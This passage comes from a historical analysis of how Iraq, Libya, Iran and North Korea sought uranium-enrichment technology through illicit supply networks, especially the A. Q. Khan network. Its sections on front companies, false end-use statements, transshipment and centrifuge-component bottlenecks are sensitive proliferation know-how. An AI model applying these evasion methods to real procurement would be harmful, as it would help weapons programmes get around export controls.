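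### Ownership, credit and end-use statements

Iraq's centrifuge programme also needed parts, and the factory it was planning needed machine tools. In October 1987 a holding company that Iraq secretly controlled bought a leading British toolmaker and renamed it Matrix Churchill. Habobi was its chairman, but its managers presented the new owners as European and Middle Eastern investors. The company had been close to bankruptcy, but two years later it had orders worth £44 million.

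Owning a manufacturer gave Iraq an exporter that wouldn't ask what the goods were for and could describe them however it liked. Matrix Churchill told British licensing officials that its machine tools were for civilian industry, although the first batch was used to make artillery rockets and similar weapons. According to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, the firm's workshops also made more than 600 centrifuge parts from Iraqi drawings in 1989 and early 1990. Inspectors later found about 150 of its machine tools in Iraq, but few if any had been working for the centrifuge programme before the war, so the firm's contribution to the nuclear effort was mostly the centrifuge parts.

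Iraq needed credit for all of this. The war with Iran had left it owing perhaps $60 billion, and few banks would lend to it. The exception was the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), an Italian state-owned bank. According to exportcontrols.info's *BNL*, the branch agreed to lend Iraq $2.16 billion for industrial goods between February 1988 and April 1989, without its head office's permission. It paid some of the money through letters of credit, under which a bank promises to pay an exporter who produces the right shipping documents, so these exporters did not have to worry about whether Iraq could pay. Another $800 million went straight into Iraqi accounts, off the branch's books.

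A glass-fibre plant, officially civilian but probably meant for missiles, depended on all of these arrangements. Matrix Churchill's sister company in Ohio ran the project, and BNL provided a letter of credit for $14.3 million. The Iraqi buyer, a front for the missile programme, wrote to American officials from an address at the Ministry of Industry. In May 1990 the Commerce Department was leaning towards refusing a licence. After pressure from the company and the Iraqi government, it decided that no licence was needed and asked only for a promise not to pass the technology to countries such as the Soviet Union.

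Iraq's procurement network lost its financing before it lost its export licences. Employees at BNL informed on their colleagues, American officials raided the branch in August 1989, and the bank stopped paying. The main subcontractor on the glass-fibre plant then stopped shipping equipment. It resumed only after a settlement in early 1990, with Iraq's military industries paying the bill themselves.

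False statements to suppliers often worked because nobody had much reason to check them. An Iraqi supply office certified that six American power supplies were for radio-frequency equipment and testing, and the manufacturer found this use consistent with the general specifications. Some went to the EMIS programme, which copied them. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes two cases that nobody referred to the State or Defense Departments, both involving Nassr, a buyer for Iraq's missile and centrifuge work.

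British officials had less excuse, because two senior Matrix Churchill employees were telling British intelligence about the military orders. The government still let most of the exports go ahead. It had a clear legal power to stop the sales, unlike in 1978, when Pakistan ordered its inverters. It chose not to use that power, partly to protect its informants and partly for fear of losing the business to other European countries. Prosecutors tried company officials for deceiving the licensing authorities, but the case collapsed in November 1992 because the defence could show that the government had known the truth and encouraged the sales.

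Iraq sometimes turned down suppliers' offers. In 1987 it asked two German companies about a foundry, supposedly for tungsten but really for shaping uranium into weapon parts. Khidir Hamza, who led the delegation, recalled that the companies saw through the cover story and offered to help devise better ones. They bid about $120 million, or $200 million with buildings. Iraq rejected the bid. Hamza's team suspected that such willing sellers might be working for Western intelligence, and the job would have brought many Germans to the secret weapons site.

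### What Iraq had by January 1991

Inspectors later judged, in a summary that the Acronym Institute reproduces, that Iraq had been at or close to success both in producing highly enriched uranium by EMIS and in making and linking basic centrifuges. They found no sign that it had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own processes, whereas a bomb takes kilograms.

The centrifuge team moved much faster. It ran single machines for many months in 1990, about two years after Stemmler's first visit, and according to exportcontrols.info, inspectors thought it was close to being able to build and operate a machine with confidence. EMIS had taken nine years to reach a similar point. Bunn cites an estimate that Schaab's help alone advanced the centrifuge work "by many months, if not years". Michael Rietz, the lawyer who defended Hinze and Schaab, said on exportcontrols.info that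 the know-how had saved Iraq research and development costs.

Some of that speed probably came from Kamel, who had the power to get money and factories for a project and started this one just before the Germans arrived. But countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took two years on average, according to Kemp, and after two years of paid help Iraq still did not quite have a reliable machine. Hired experts most likely let a country with poor workshops get somewhere near the pace of countries with good ones.

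The hired experts also sped up only the part of the work they knew. EMIS, the slower route, was in some ways closer to a working plant than the centrifuge route was. Iraq had produced industrial quantities of the uranium compound that EMIS uses, but it had made uranium hexafluoride for the centrifuges only in the laboratory. Most of the buildings at Tarmiya, the EMIS site, were finished, while construction of the planned centrifuge factory at Al Furat was far behind schedule.

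### Bad management or bad luck

exportcontrols.info holds that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had centrifuge plants by the mid-1990s producing enough uranium for several weapons a year. On this view the war stopped a programme that was about to succeed. The UN embargo of August 1990 cut off imports, including a machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors that Schaab was supposed to spend weeks programming in Iraq. Bombing followed in January. An Iraqi progress report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) obtained later appears to show work on the weapon itself ending that same month.

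Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, puts more weight on the Iraqi state. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), which draws on interviews with scientists and officials and compares Iraq with Libya, she argues that Saddam Hussein's government was poorly equipped to manage or monitor a project of this kind. Saddam had few reliable ways to check what his scientists and their bosses told him.

A meeting in Baghdad in September 1989 fits her argument closely. Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge programme, begged Schaab to sign a delivery schedule that Schaab said he could not meet. Obeidi was shaking, and said his superiors would "cut off my head". Hinze took Schaab aside and told him that he didn't have to keep to the schedule, but that Obeidi must not get into trouble. Schaab signed, so Obeidi's superiors had a firm timetable that the suppliers already knew would not be met.

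There are other signs of weak control. Iraq signed the foundry contract without making sure it covered the right iron, and redesigned buildings to hold the longer Urenco centrifuge before it had a working short one. In late 1988 it also decided to equip a factory for thousands of centrifuges without a tested prototype. Exportcontrols.info's *Table List of Key Contracts or Orders for the Al Furat* includes six orders from January 1989 alone. The factory decision is easier to defend, because the planners knew a design change might make the equipment useless but feared that Western governments would cut off supplies if they waited. The embargo soon proved them right. In 1995 Iraq handed over 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than a thousand centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium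 and Plutonium*.

The two explanations mostly cover different years. Poor management helps to explain why Iraq had only grams of enriched uranium in 1990, after nine years of trying. It can't explain why the work stopped a few months later, and Braut-Hegghammer herself counts Iraq as a country that nearly succeeded. The explanations do conflict over what would have happened without the war, and her argument is a good reason to distrust the mid-1990s date. Iraq was missing its own deadlines for rotors and buildings, and it still had to learn to make centrifuge feed gas in quantity. More years of open trade might well have given it a bomb, but probably later than planned.

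## Libya: an enrichment plant ordered from the Khan network

Libya tried to buy an entire enrichment plant, along with uranium to feed it and a workshop to make some of its parts, from the network that A. Q. Khan had first assembled for Pakistan. No other state has come so close to buying a nuclear weapons programme ready-made. Pakistan bought centrifuge parts, and Iraq hired people who knew how to design a centrifuge. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, eight years after making Khan its main supplier, without having enriched any uranium.

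Most of the record comes from IAEA inspectors, who questioned Libyan officials and members of the network and compared their answers with shipping and payment records. The agency published its findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004), a follow-up with the same title (August 2004) and a closing report with a similar title (2008). Libya gave the inspectors prompt access but at first left out its pre-1995 dealings with Khan. According to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya corrected its account only after members of the network had given the IAEA a different one.

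### Earlier purchases

Between 1978 and 1981, Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, from Niger. Centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride, so in 1984 Libya ordered a conversion plant, built in movable modules, from a Japanese company through an intermediary. The plant came without instructions for assembling or running it, and without the equipment to make uranium hexafluoride, although Libya had ordered that equipment too. The IAEA's reports differ on whether most of the modules arrived from 1986 onward or in 1994. Libya did not begin assembling them until the late 1990s and never ran uranium through them.

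Libya's first attempt to build a centrifuge also failed. A European specialist worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they had no working machine when he left.

Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The senior official who met him turned it down because he rightly thought Libya lacked the people and industry for it. Libya nevertheless made a deal in 1991 for drawings and some components of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge, but then decided that what it had received was not worth the price. A UN embargo in 1992 held up the rest. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and took some of it.

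In 1995 Libya went back to Khan. It had set up, or was about to set up, new institutes for casting, welding and machining, but it had done little else to answer the objection the official had raised in 1984.

### What Libya ordered and what arrived

Libya called Pakistan's two centrifuge types the L-1 and the L-2. It used the older L-1 for a pilot plant and chose the faster L-2 for full production.

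| Goods | What arrived | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | From 1997: 20 complete machines and most parts for 200 more | Aluminium rotors and magnets for the 200 |
| L-2 centrifuges | September 2000: two machines. From December 2002: parts for an order of 5,000, later raised to 10,000 | All the rotating parts |
| Uranium hexafluoride | September 2000 and February 2001: about 2 tonnes | The other 18 tonnes that Libya had discussed with the network |
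| Supporting equipment for the L-2 plant | Some, which Libya left in its boxes | A complete set awaiting shipment from another African country |
| Machine workshop | Late 2001: machine tools and a furnace | Tubing that Libya had paid for |
| Training abroad | Courses in welding, machining, gas handling, quality control and other skills | Practice in assembling or running a centrifuge |
| Weapon design | Late 2001 or early 2002: documents on design and manufacture | Part of what would have been a full set |

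Press reports usually put the price of Libya's order at about $100 million. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency published no total. If the press figure is roughly right, the order was cheap compared with Iraq's program, which spent more than that on the buildings at Tarmiya alone.

Some of the goods were second-hand, and at least one L-1 centrifuge casing had been in use in the supplier's country until 1987. Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on centrifuge parts, which briefly suggested that Libya had got further than it admitted, but they traced the contamination to the machines' earlier use abroad.

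The uranium hexafluoride would not have been enough for a first bomb by the IAEA's measure, which is roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Two tonnes of the gas, made from natural uranium, contain a little under 10 kilograms, and no enrichment plant recovers all of that. Libya had about 1,600 tonnes of uranium stored in drums in the desert at Sabha but could not convert it into the gas. Its scientists asked the government to buy conversion equipment in 1995, but the government never did.

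Nobody has established where the gas came from. Khan told an associate that it had been flown from Pakistan. The IAEA worked out the route the cylinders took, but the impurities in the gas matched nothing in its databases. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the agency also had uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea (*IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*, 2004).

### The people and workshops

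Khan supplied the designs, and the complete machines came from his laboratory's surplus. Middlemen did nearly everything else, and placed orders with firms that often did not know who the customer was. The IAEA lists thirteen countries as sources of L-2 components and equipment. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* (2012), estimate that the network had more than fifty key people.

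The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) gives the fullest account of who did what. It relies heavily on statements by B. S. A. Tahir, who had a strong motive to spread the blame. Tahir was a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who met Khan through contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. By the time of the Libyan order, he was Khan's closest associate and arranged manufacturing, shipping and payments to suppliers.

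A Swiss family, the Tinners, did much of the engineering. Friedrich Tinner had supplied Khan since the 1970s and now provided valves and other components, many from European companies. His son Marco bought machine tools and kept the accounts, and his other son, Urs, supervised production in Malaysia. Gotthard Lerch, the former Leybold Heraeus employee, was responsible for the equipment that feeds gas into the cascades and draws it off, and worked on it with two engineers in South Africa. This is very probably the equipment that Libyan engineers studied on a training visit but never received.

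Suppliers in Turkey provided electrical cabinets, voltage regulators and castings. A British businessman drew up the plans for Libya's machine workshop, according to Tahir, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use one of the machines.

### The Malaysian factory

The parts that later exposed the network came from Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory with about thirty permanent staff outside Kuala Lumpur. Tahir brought it an order worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million, and said the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Urs Tinner joined as a technical consultant in April 2002.

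SCOPE's machinists cut aluminium tube and bar to the shapes on his drawings. They could make the parts well without knowing what they were for, and the parts were all static pieces, such as casings and flanges, that revealed little about their purpose. The aluminium was not a controlled material, and it came openly from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals company. When the police showed photographs of the finished parts to Malaysia's nuclear agencies, specialists there could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge.

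Whenever the factory finished a part, Tinner took back his drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, a normal concern for a customer's engineer, and the staff believed him.

Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai, and Tahir sent the goods on to Libya. This practice, called transshipment, can hide a cargo's destination by routing it through a third country. SCOPE's papers mention only Dubai. Malaysian law did not cover parts of this kind. Even a catch-all control, which requires a licence for any item the exporter knows or suspects is for weapons use, would have depended on someone at SCOPE becoming suspicious.

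The police concluded that SCOPE's managers knew nothing. That may be right, but the police were clearing a domestic company with powerful owners. According to Surf Wiki's *Scomi Precision Engineering nuclear scandal*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the prime minister's son controlled the parent group, and in 2009 the US State Department announced sanctions on the group's chief executive. Albright and Rietz also count SCOPE's directors among the network's members who escaped prosecution, though none of this makes it likely that the machinists knew.

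The Tinners, who did know, earned much more. Swiss judges later heard evidence that Tahir had paid them 22.5 million francs, which was at least $12 million and more than three times the value of SCOPE's whole order.

### Why the plant never ran

In May 2004 the IAEA called the network "of decisive importance" to Libya's weapons programme. That judgement seems right, since nearly all the technology came from abroad. Libya would have had no significant programme without the network's help, and it was still a long way from having a working plant.

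The L-1 machines are the best test of Libya's ability to use what it bought because nobody interfered with them for several years. Twenty arrived in 1997, already assembled. Libya had run one successfully by October 2000, according to the IAEA's 2008 report, while the 2004 report mentions only tests in 2002. If the earlier date is right, Libya took three years to get a finished centrifuge to run properly, a year longer than Kemp's average for developing a simple one from scratch. A shortage of instruments, some of which arrived only around the end of 1999, may have caused part of the delay. But the training had also left out the most useful part, how to assemble and run a centrifuge.

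In late 2000 Libya began to install three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. It had twenty complete centrifuges, enough to fill the first cascade and about half of the second. None was finished by April 2002, when Libya packed up the equipment and moved it for fear of discovery.

Braut-Hegghammer blames the programme's failure on the Libyan state. Muammar Gaddafi had deliberately weakened its institutions, leaving them unable to plan or supervise a large technical project. In her view Libya, unlike Iraq, never came close to building a nuclear weapon. Some of the IAEA's findings support her. The programme passed from one government body to another so often that Libya lost many of its records. Libya also spent heavily on centrifuges while doing almost nothing about the gas they needed. Its own scientists had pointed out the gap, so this was a failure of planning more than of skill. Her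 account fits less well with the finding that the same person ran the programme from 1995 to the end.

The L-2 order failed because Libya had thousands of aluminium casings but no rotors, and a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor. Assembly errors played no part, because Libya had not opened the boxes.

The network seems to have expected Libya to make the missing rotors itself in the machine workshop, which Tahir described as a place to make components that Libya could not get elsewhere. If so, Khan's suppliers made the easy parts themselves and left the hardest one to the customer with the least experience. Even H+H, with Busse's advice, had failed to make good steel rotors for Iraq, and Libya would have had to rely on a new workshop and a few technicians trained in Spain.

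Libya was also badly placed to notice if it was being overcharged or given less than it paid for. Its officials said that some components they ordered never arrived. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that Khan's suppliers might have cheated Libya, the goods might have been returned to the sender, or someone else might have them.

Even without interference, Libya would still have needed rotors, a supply of gas and people who could run a cascade. The Wisconsin Project judged in *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) that Libya was years from a weapon, but noted how much it had collected while under UN sanctions and international inspection. That concern is reasonable, because a more capable state with the same supplier might have got much further.

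### The search of the BBC China

On 4 October 2003 the authorities at Taranto, in southern Italy, searched a German-owned cargo ship called the BBC China and took off five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai. The containers held about 25,000 aluminium parts, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge takes one casing, that was enough for a little over a fifth of the L-2 order. Tahir had sent the goods through Dubai to hide their origin, but they were still in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. Five weeks later the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, were in Kuala Lumpur asking the police about the factory.

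The search of the BBC China missed a container of L-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya renounced the programme. The Libyans reported it to the IAEA. Tahir said that castings for the machine workshop had also got through on the ship, and that two weeks after the search he had sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai without trouble. The Malaysian police thought this cast doubt on the whole operation. More likely, the searchers had a tip about particular boxes and knew nothing about the others.

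The tip probably came from the Tinners. Friedrich told a Swiss court that he had made the first contact with the CIA. On 18 June 2003 the family signed a contract with one of the agency's front companies for a million dollars. According to press reports, Urs worked for the CIA from 2000 or 2001, but he did not confirm this in court. Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting* reports that he says he told the agency in 2003 about equipment on its way to Libya. The CIA has not commented.

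If the June date is right, the Americans had a source inside the factory for at least its last two months of shipments. A single network supplied Libya, and the people who ran its production line could expose all of it at once.

### Why Libya gave the programme up

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was abandoning its nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programmes. The Bush administration attributed the decision partly to the seizure. When Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, visited Tripoli in 2008, she instead presented Libya as an example of a country that had made a strategic change of direction.

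The dates support Rice's version, at least for how it began. Libyan officials had approached Britain about giving up their weapons in March 2003, seven months before the ship reached Taranto. Libya had spent years trying to end its isolation. It had settled with the families of those killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, and the UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003. American sanctions were still in force, and Libya wanted them lifted too.

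But the deliveries continued after the talks started. SCOPE's last shipment left for Dubai in August, and the BBC China was carrying parts to Libya in October. Either Libya was keeping its options open or it had overlooked cancelling the order. The seizure made it much harder to keep buying while negotiating, because it showed the Libyans that their negotiating partners knew what they had been buying.

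The 1992 embargo stopped Libya's first deal with Khan, but Libya still wanted a bomb and went back to him three years later. This is a good reason to think that the change in what Libya wanted mattered more than the loss of one cargo. The seizure probably helps explain why Libya gave up everything within weeks. Libya also had less to lose than its spending suggests, because most of the plant was still in boxes. By March 2004 the United States had shipped all the centrifuge equipment out of the country.

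### The Tinners' files

Swiss investigators began looking into the Tinners in 2004 and seized their computers. Files on them included plans for nuclear weapons. American officials pressed Switzerland to treat the family leniently, and in November 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, secretly ordered the destruction of all the evidence in the case. Albright and Rietz estimate that it included about 900,000 files.

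The Council said it decided to destroy everything to keep the plans out of the wrong hands. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, was unconvinced. In *Fall Tinner* (2009), it noted that the Council considered the risk from the plans sixteen months after the justice ministry learned of them. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a nuclear-armed state that would let Swiss prosecutors keep using them, but the Council never discussed this. The committee judged the decision to destroy everything disproportionate.

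The attempt to destroy the files also failed. The GPDel later reported that copies of some of them had turned up at the federal prosecutor's office in December 2008. In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the justice ministry said that this time it would destroy only the small part that contained weapon plans.

The Tinners pleaded guilty in September 2012 to helping Libya's weapons programme. Swissinfo reported sentences of 50 months for Urs, 41 months for Marco and a suspended two years for Friedrich. The sons had already served their time awaiting trial, so nobody went back to prison. Jordans and Keaten report in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that the plea bargain treated the family's work for the CIA as a reason for leniency. But the judges thought the family had helped the Americans mainly for money and to avoid punishment, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay. They accepted the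 deal because the government had destroyed evidence, and a full trial might have collapsed without it.

Four members of the Khan network received heavy penalties compared with the others. A German court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years in prison, of which he served two. His two associates in South Africa received long, mostly suspended sentences and served the rest mainly under house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charging him.

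The weapon plans are the part of the affair that remains unresolved. Libya's paper set described an old Chinese warhead. Albright (2008) reported in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that the Tinners' computers held designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?*, he thought these would have suited Iran and North Korea, which both had trouble making a warhead small enough for their missiles. The advanced design was reportedly also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. Albright told KPBS (2008) that it could have been copied many times. The IAEA was also worried by how much of the network's material was electronic. Libya received its complete sets of centrifuge drawings, with instructions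 for assembly and testing, on two compact discs, which are easier to copy than Stemmler's papers.

Libya had the warhead plans for about two years and said it never checked whether they were genuine. The IAEA found this surprising because Libya was spending so much on enrichment. But the agency found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not have made a weapon's components. A copied design would be far more useful to a state that already had fissile material and its own engineers, and investigators have not established whether the network sold one to such a state.

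## Iran and North Korea: buyers that learned to make their own centrifuges

Between 1994 and 1996, the Khan network delivered to Iran some of the centrifuge parts that Libya had ordered in the early 1990s. Libya never enriched any uranium, but by November 2007 Iran had fed gas into almost 3,000 centrifuges. North Korea, another of Khan's customers, showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010. Iran and North Korea both bought designs and samples and then worked out how to make the machines themselves, which took each country at least ten years.

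### What Iran bought from Khan

Like Pakistan, Iran first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. Before the 1979 revolution it had contracts worth about $10 billion with French, German, British and American suppliers, including one for a pilot plant to enrich uranium with lasers. These came to nothing after the revolution. In the mid-1980s Iran approached at least seven countries about reactors, without success. It obtained technology from China for making uranium hexafluoride, but nobody would openly sell it a way to enrich the gas. So it turned to the black market, according to its officials' account in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007).

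In January 2005 Iran showed inspectors one handwritten page, which it described as the only surviving record of a foreign intermediary's 1987 offer. According to the IAEA (2006), the offer covered a disassembled centrifuge with its drawings, plans for a "complete plant" and materials for 2,000 machines. The head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had written to the prime minister about the project in February 1987, insisting on secrecy, and the prime minister endorsed it within a week.

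Iran says it accepted only some components of one or two centrifuges and their drawings. It also told the IAEA (2005) that it had bought several other items listed in the offer directly from other suppliers. The offer showed the Iranians what a centrifuge plant required, and they didn't have to get all of it from Khan.

The network's papers included a fifteen-page document on turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a step towards a bomb. Iran said it had never asked for the document. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had done this kind of casting, but it was still asking Pakistan about the document in 2007.

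A second offer followed in 1993. Iran says the network approached it through an Iranian company, but members of the network gave a different account, and the IAEA could not confirm either. There is less dispute about the goods. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* describes components for 500 P-1 centrifuges, which reached Iran in two shipments. Most were parts that Libya had ordered.

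The network's parts were poor, so at a meeting in Dubai in 1996 it compensated Iran with a full set of general drawings for the P-2, Pakistan's better centrifuge. Members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA. Copying the drawings cost the sellers almost nothing, and the Iranians could not yet use them.

### Twelve years to a working centrifuge

Iran successfully tested P-1 centrifuges only at the end of the 1990s, about twelve years after it received the first drawings. Kemp found that countries working alone on a simple design took an average of two years.

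Effort probably explains much of the difference. Iran told the IAEA that it had only three researchers until 1993 and kept the staff small until 1997. It also said it never asked the network for technical help in those first six years. The IAEA called this account "not inconsistent" with its findings, which falls short of confirming it. But Iran would have had little need to invent such slow results to hide a crash programme.

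The design was also hard to copy, and Montgomery argues that it caused Iran and Libya all the problems it had caused Pakistan. They received worn or broken parts along with the incomplete plans, and had nobody to explain either. Khan said that the two customers "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Through the 1990s Iran struggled to make the components and to assemble them into reliable machines. The questions it sent the network in this period, which the IAEA later learned about, are evidence of these problems.

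Iran left the P-2 drawings alone for even longer. It said it did not start work on them until 2002 because it could not yet make such a machine. Inspectors had reason to be suspicious, since Iran had left the P-2 out of its disclosures and acknowledged it only after they found the plans. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), Iran also said it had bought nothing abroad for the P-2, which the IAEA contradicted. But by 2007 the agency had found no credible evidence that Iran acquired P-2 machines or parts during the gap. Iran's explanation is believable because it was doing so badly with the easier centrifuge.

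When work on the P-2 did start, a private company carried it out under contract, using a modified design. A workshop on a military site made the rotors from composite material, avoiding the maraging-steel rotor that H+H had failed to make for Iraq. The company's owner said he could find everything in Iran except bearings, oils and magnets. He obtained 150 magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders. The contract ended in March 2003, and his later attempts to get magnets also failed.

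A contractor with a few prototypes needs only about 150 magnets, but a plant needs thousands. The contractor had made the most difficult part himself but was stuck without the magnets, which are a minor part.

### The plant at Natanz

Iran had meanwhile decided to build its first large enrichment plant with the P-1, which it called the IR-1. It secretly assembled and tested centrifuges at a site called Kalaye from 1997 to 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure*. It chose Natanz, in central Iran, for the plant. It bought vacuum equipment, maraging steel and strong aluminium abroad but made the centrifuge components in Iranian workshops, most of which belonged to military companies.

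People outside government revealed the project in August 2002, before Iran had enriched more than test quantities of uranium. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 during negotiations with European governments and resumed it in January 2006. That April it began testing a complete cascade of 164 machines and reported producing tiny amounts of enriched uranium, as Wood and colleagues recount. By November 2007 it had installed eighteen such cascades at Natanz, or 2,952 machines.

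Iran's centrifuges performed poorly. Between February and November 2007 Iran fed about 1,240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride into the cascades, less than the IAEA expected for a plant of that design. Iran claimed enrichment of up to 4.8 per cent, but the highest level in the agency's samples was 4.0 per cent. Iran had enough gas to feed in more, since it had produced about 266 tonnes since 2004, more than two hundred times the amount it fed into the machines.

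Even a well-made IR-1 was a weak machine; the Arms Control Association notes that a P-2 enriches uranium twice as fast. Iran knew it was mass-producing a bad design, but it had spent almost twenty years learning to make it and had no better one ready. Montgomery dates Iran's first test of a new centrifuge design to 2009. But Iran told the IAEA in November 2007 that it was already spinning a new generation of machines without uranium, so Montgomery probably means a different model or a fuller test. Iran later installed several newer types with composite rotors, starting with the IR-2m, a descendant of the P-2.

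### What a known design gave away

A centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as an ordinary food-service building, according to Wood and colleagues, and it leaks so little gas that nobody could detect the leak from more than a few kilometres away. Orders for parts are easier to spot, as Britain had found with Pakistan's inverters. Montgomery points out that Khan's customers all used the same parts, so once governments had identified them, they could watch for the orders. A government with a list of P-2 components would have known what the Iranian magnet order was for, even if the supplier who cancelled it did not.

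Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which Iran blamed on contaminated used components it had bought. This explanation countered the charge that Iran had made the uranium itself, but it also led inspectors to Pakistan. Pakistan at first refused to provide samples of its own uranium for comparison.

Imported equipment could also be sabotaged before it reached the plant. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, who ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in 2007 that about fifty centrifuges at Natanz had blown up after someone tampered with imported power supplies.

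The most famous attack used Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel. It infected industrial controllers at Natanz and made centrifuges run at the wrong speeds while operators saw normal readings. Montgomery thinks knowledge gained from exposing the Khan network helped the saboteurs. This is plausible, because the speeds at which a rotor shakes depend on its design, and the United States had Libya's machines to study.

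Outside analysts estimate that the Stuxnet worm damaged roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges. By then Iran could make its own IR-1s, so it replaced them and kept enriching. The worm delayed the programme but did not come close to ending it. A buyer who depended on Khan for replacements would have had nowhere to get them, since his network had collapsed six years earlier.

By making more of its own equipment, Iran left outsiders fewer imported parts to tamper with in transit, but it also needed factories, which were vulnerable to attack. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled its newer centrifuges.

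### North Korea and the aluminium tubes

North Korea chose the P-2. Accounts of how it got the design rest mostly on inference, because inspectors have never questioned its officials about Khan as they did officials in Iran and Libya. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who visited North Korea repeatedly, summarized the evidence in slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He drew on work by Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan to list dealings with Khan from 1993, training for North Korean specialists at Khan's laboratory, and a delivery of about two dozen centrifuges around 2000.

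If that is right, North Korea got much less hardware than Iran but much better help, because its specialists could watch people who made and ran centrifuges for a living. Iran received parts for 500 machines and spent years working out on its own what was wrong with them.

North Korea still needed material, and its orders for aluminium tube exposed its uranium program. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005) relays a Japanese newspaper's report that North Korea acquired 150 tons from Russia and tried to get another 200 tons from Germany. The newspaper cited former American officials, who said Washington knew about this months before October 2002.

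In April 2003, German authorities at Hamburg stopped a cargo of 214 tubes weighing 22 tonnes. It was addressed to a North Korean company called Nam Chon Gang, according to Space War, citing Der Spiegel. If the Japanese figure is correct, the shipment was about a tenth of what North Korea wanted from Germany. The head of the German firm Optronic went on trial in Stuttgart that October, accused of breaking export law and assisting North Korea's nuclear programme, according to DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003).

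The tubes had what Montgomery calls "tell-tale dimensions". They were presumably for casings, because a P-2 has a steel rotor. Montgomery thinks governments could have used this intelligence to constrain the programme if they had handled it better.

The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* argues that American officials read too much into the orders. Some treated the tubes as proof that North Korea was building a large plant, but tubes of this alloy are easy to buy and have other uses. An order for them doesn't show that a plant exists or how soon one will be ready. The Libyan case also showed that casings are useless without rotors.

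The objection was sound, even though North Korea turned out to have a plant. As late as July 2008, according to Wood and colleagues, the public evidence was little more than reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents. The tubes were good evidence of North Korea's intentions but poor evidence of its progress, and a government planning its response needed to know both.

### The first bomb used plutonium

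North Korea could also make a bomb from plutonium. It had its own reactor at Yongbyon and a plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel, though it had frozen both under a 1994 agreement with the United States. Its first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium, and Montgomery concludes that Khan's help did not materially speed up that test.

This is true of the engineering, but the purchases may have affected the timing politically. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*, a senior North Korean diplomat, Kang Sok Ju, reportedly admitted to a programme, though North Korean officials denied it for years afterwards. The freeze collapsed within months. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and extracted more plutonium.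 The two governments had other quarrels, and the freeze might have failed anyway. But the purchases, which were meant to provide a second route to the bomb, probably contributed to North Korea's return to plutonium production.

The plutonium route also gave North Korea more time to develop centrifuges. Hecker estimated in 2010 that the country had 24 to 42 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to eight simple weapons. It also already had an organisation experienced in building and running nuclear plants. Khan's other customers lacked that experience when they began.

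### The hall that Hecker saw

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues to a building at Yongbyon that he had visited in February 2008, when it was a disused fuel factory. He expected at most a few small cascades. From an observation window he saw two long halls full of centrifuges, and a control room that he thought would fit in any modern American plant. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) carefully separates what he saw from what his hosts told him.

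| Question | What Hecker saw | What officials told him | What he inferred |
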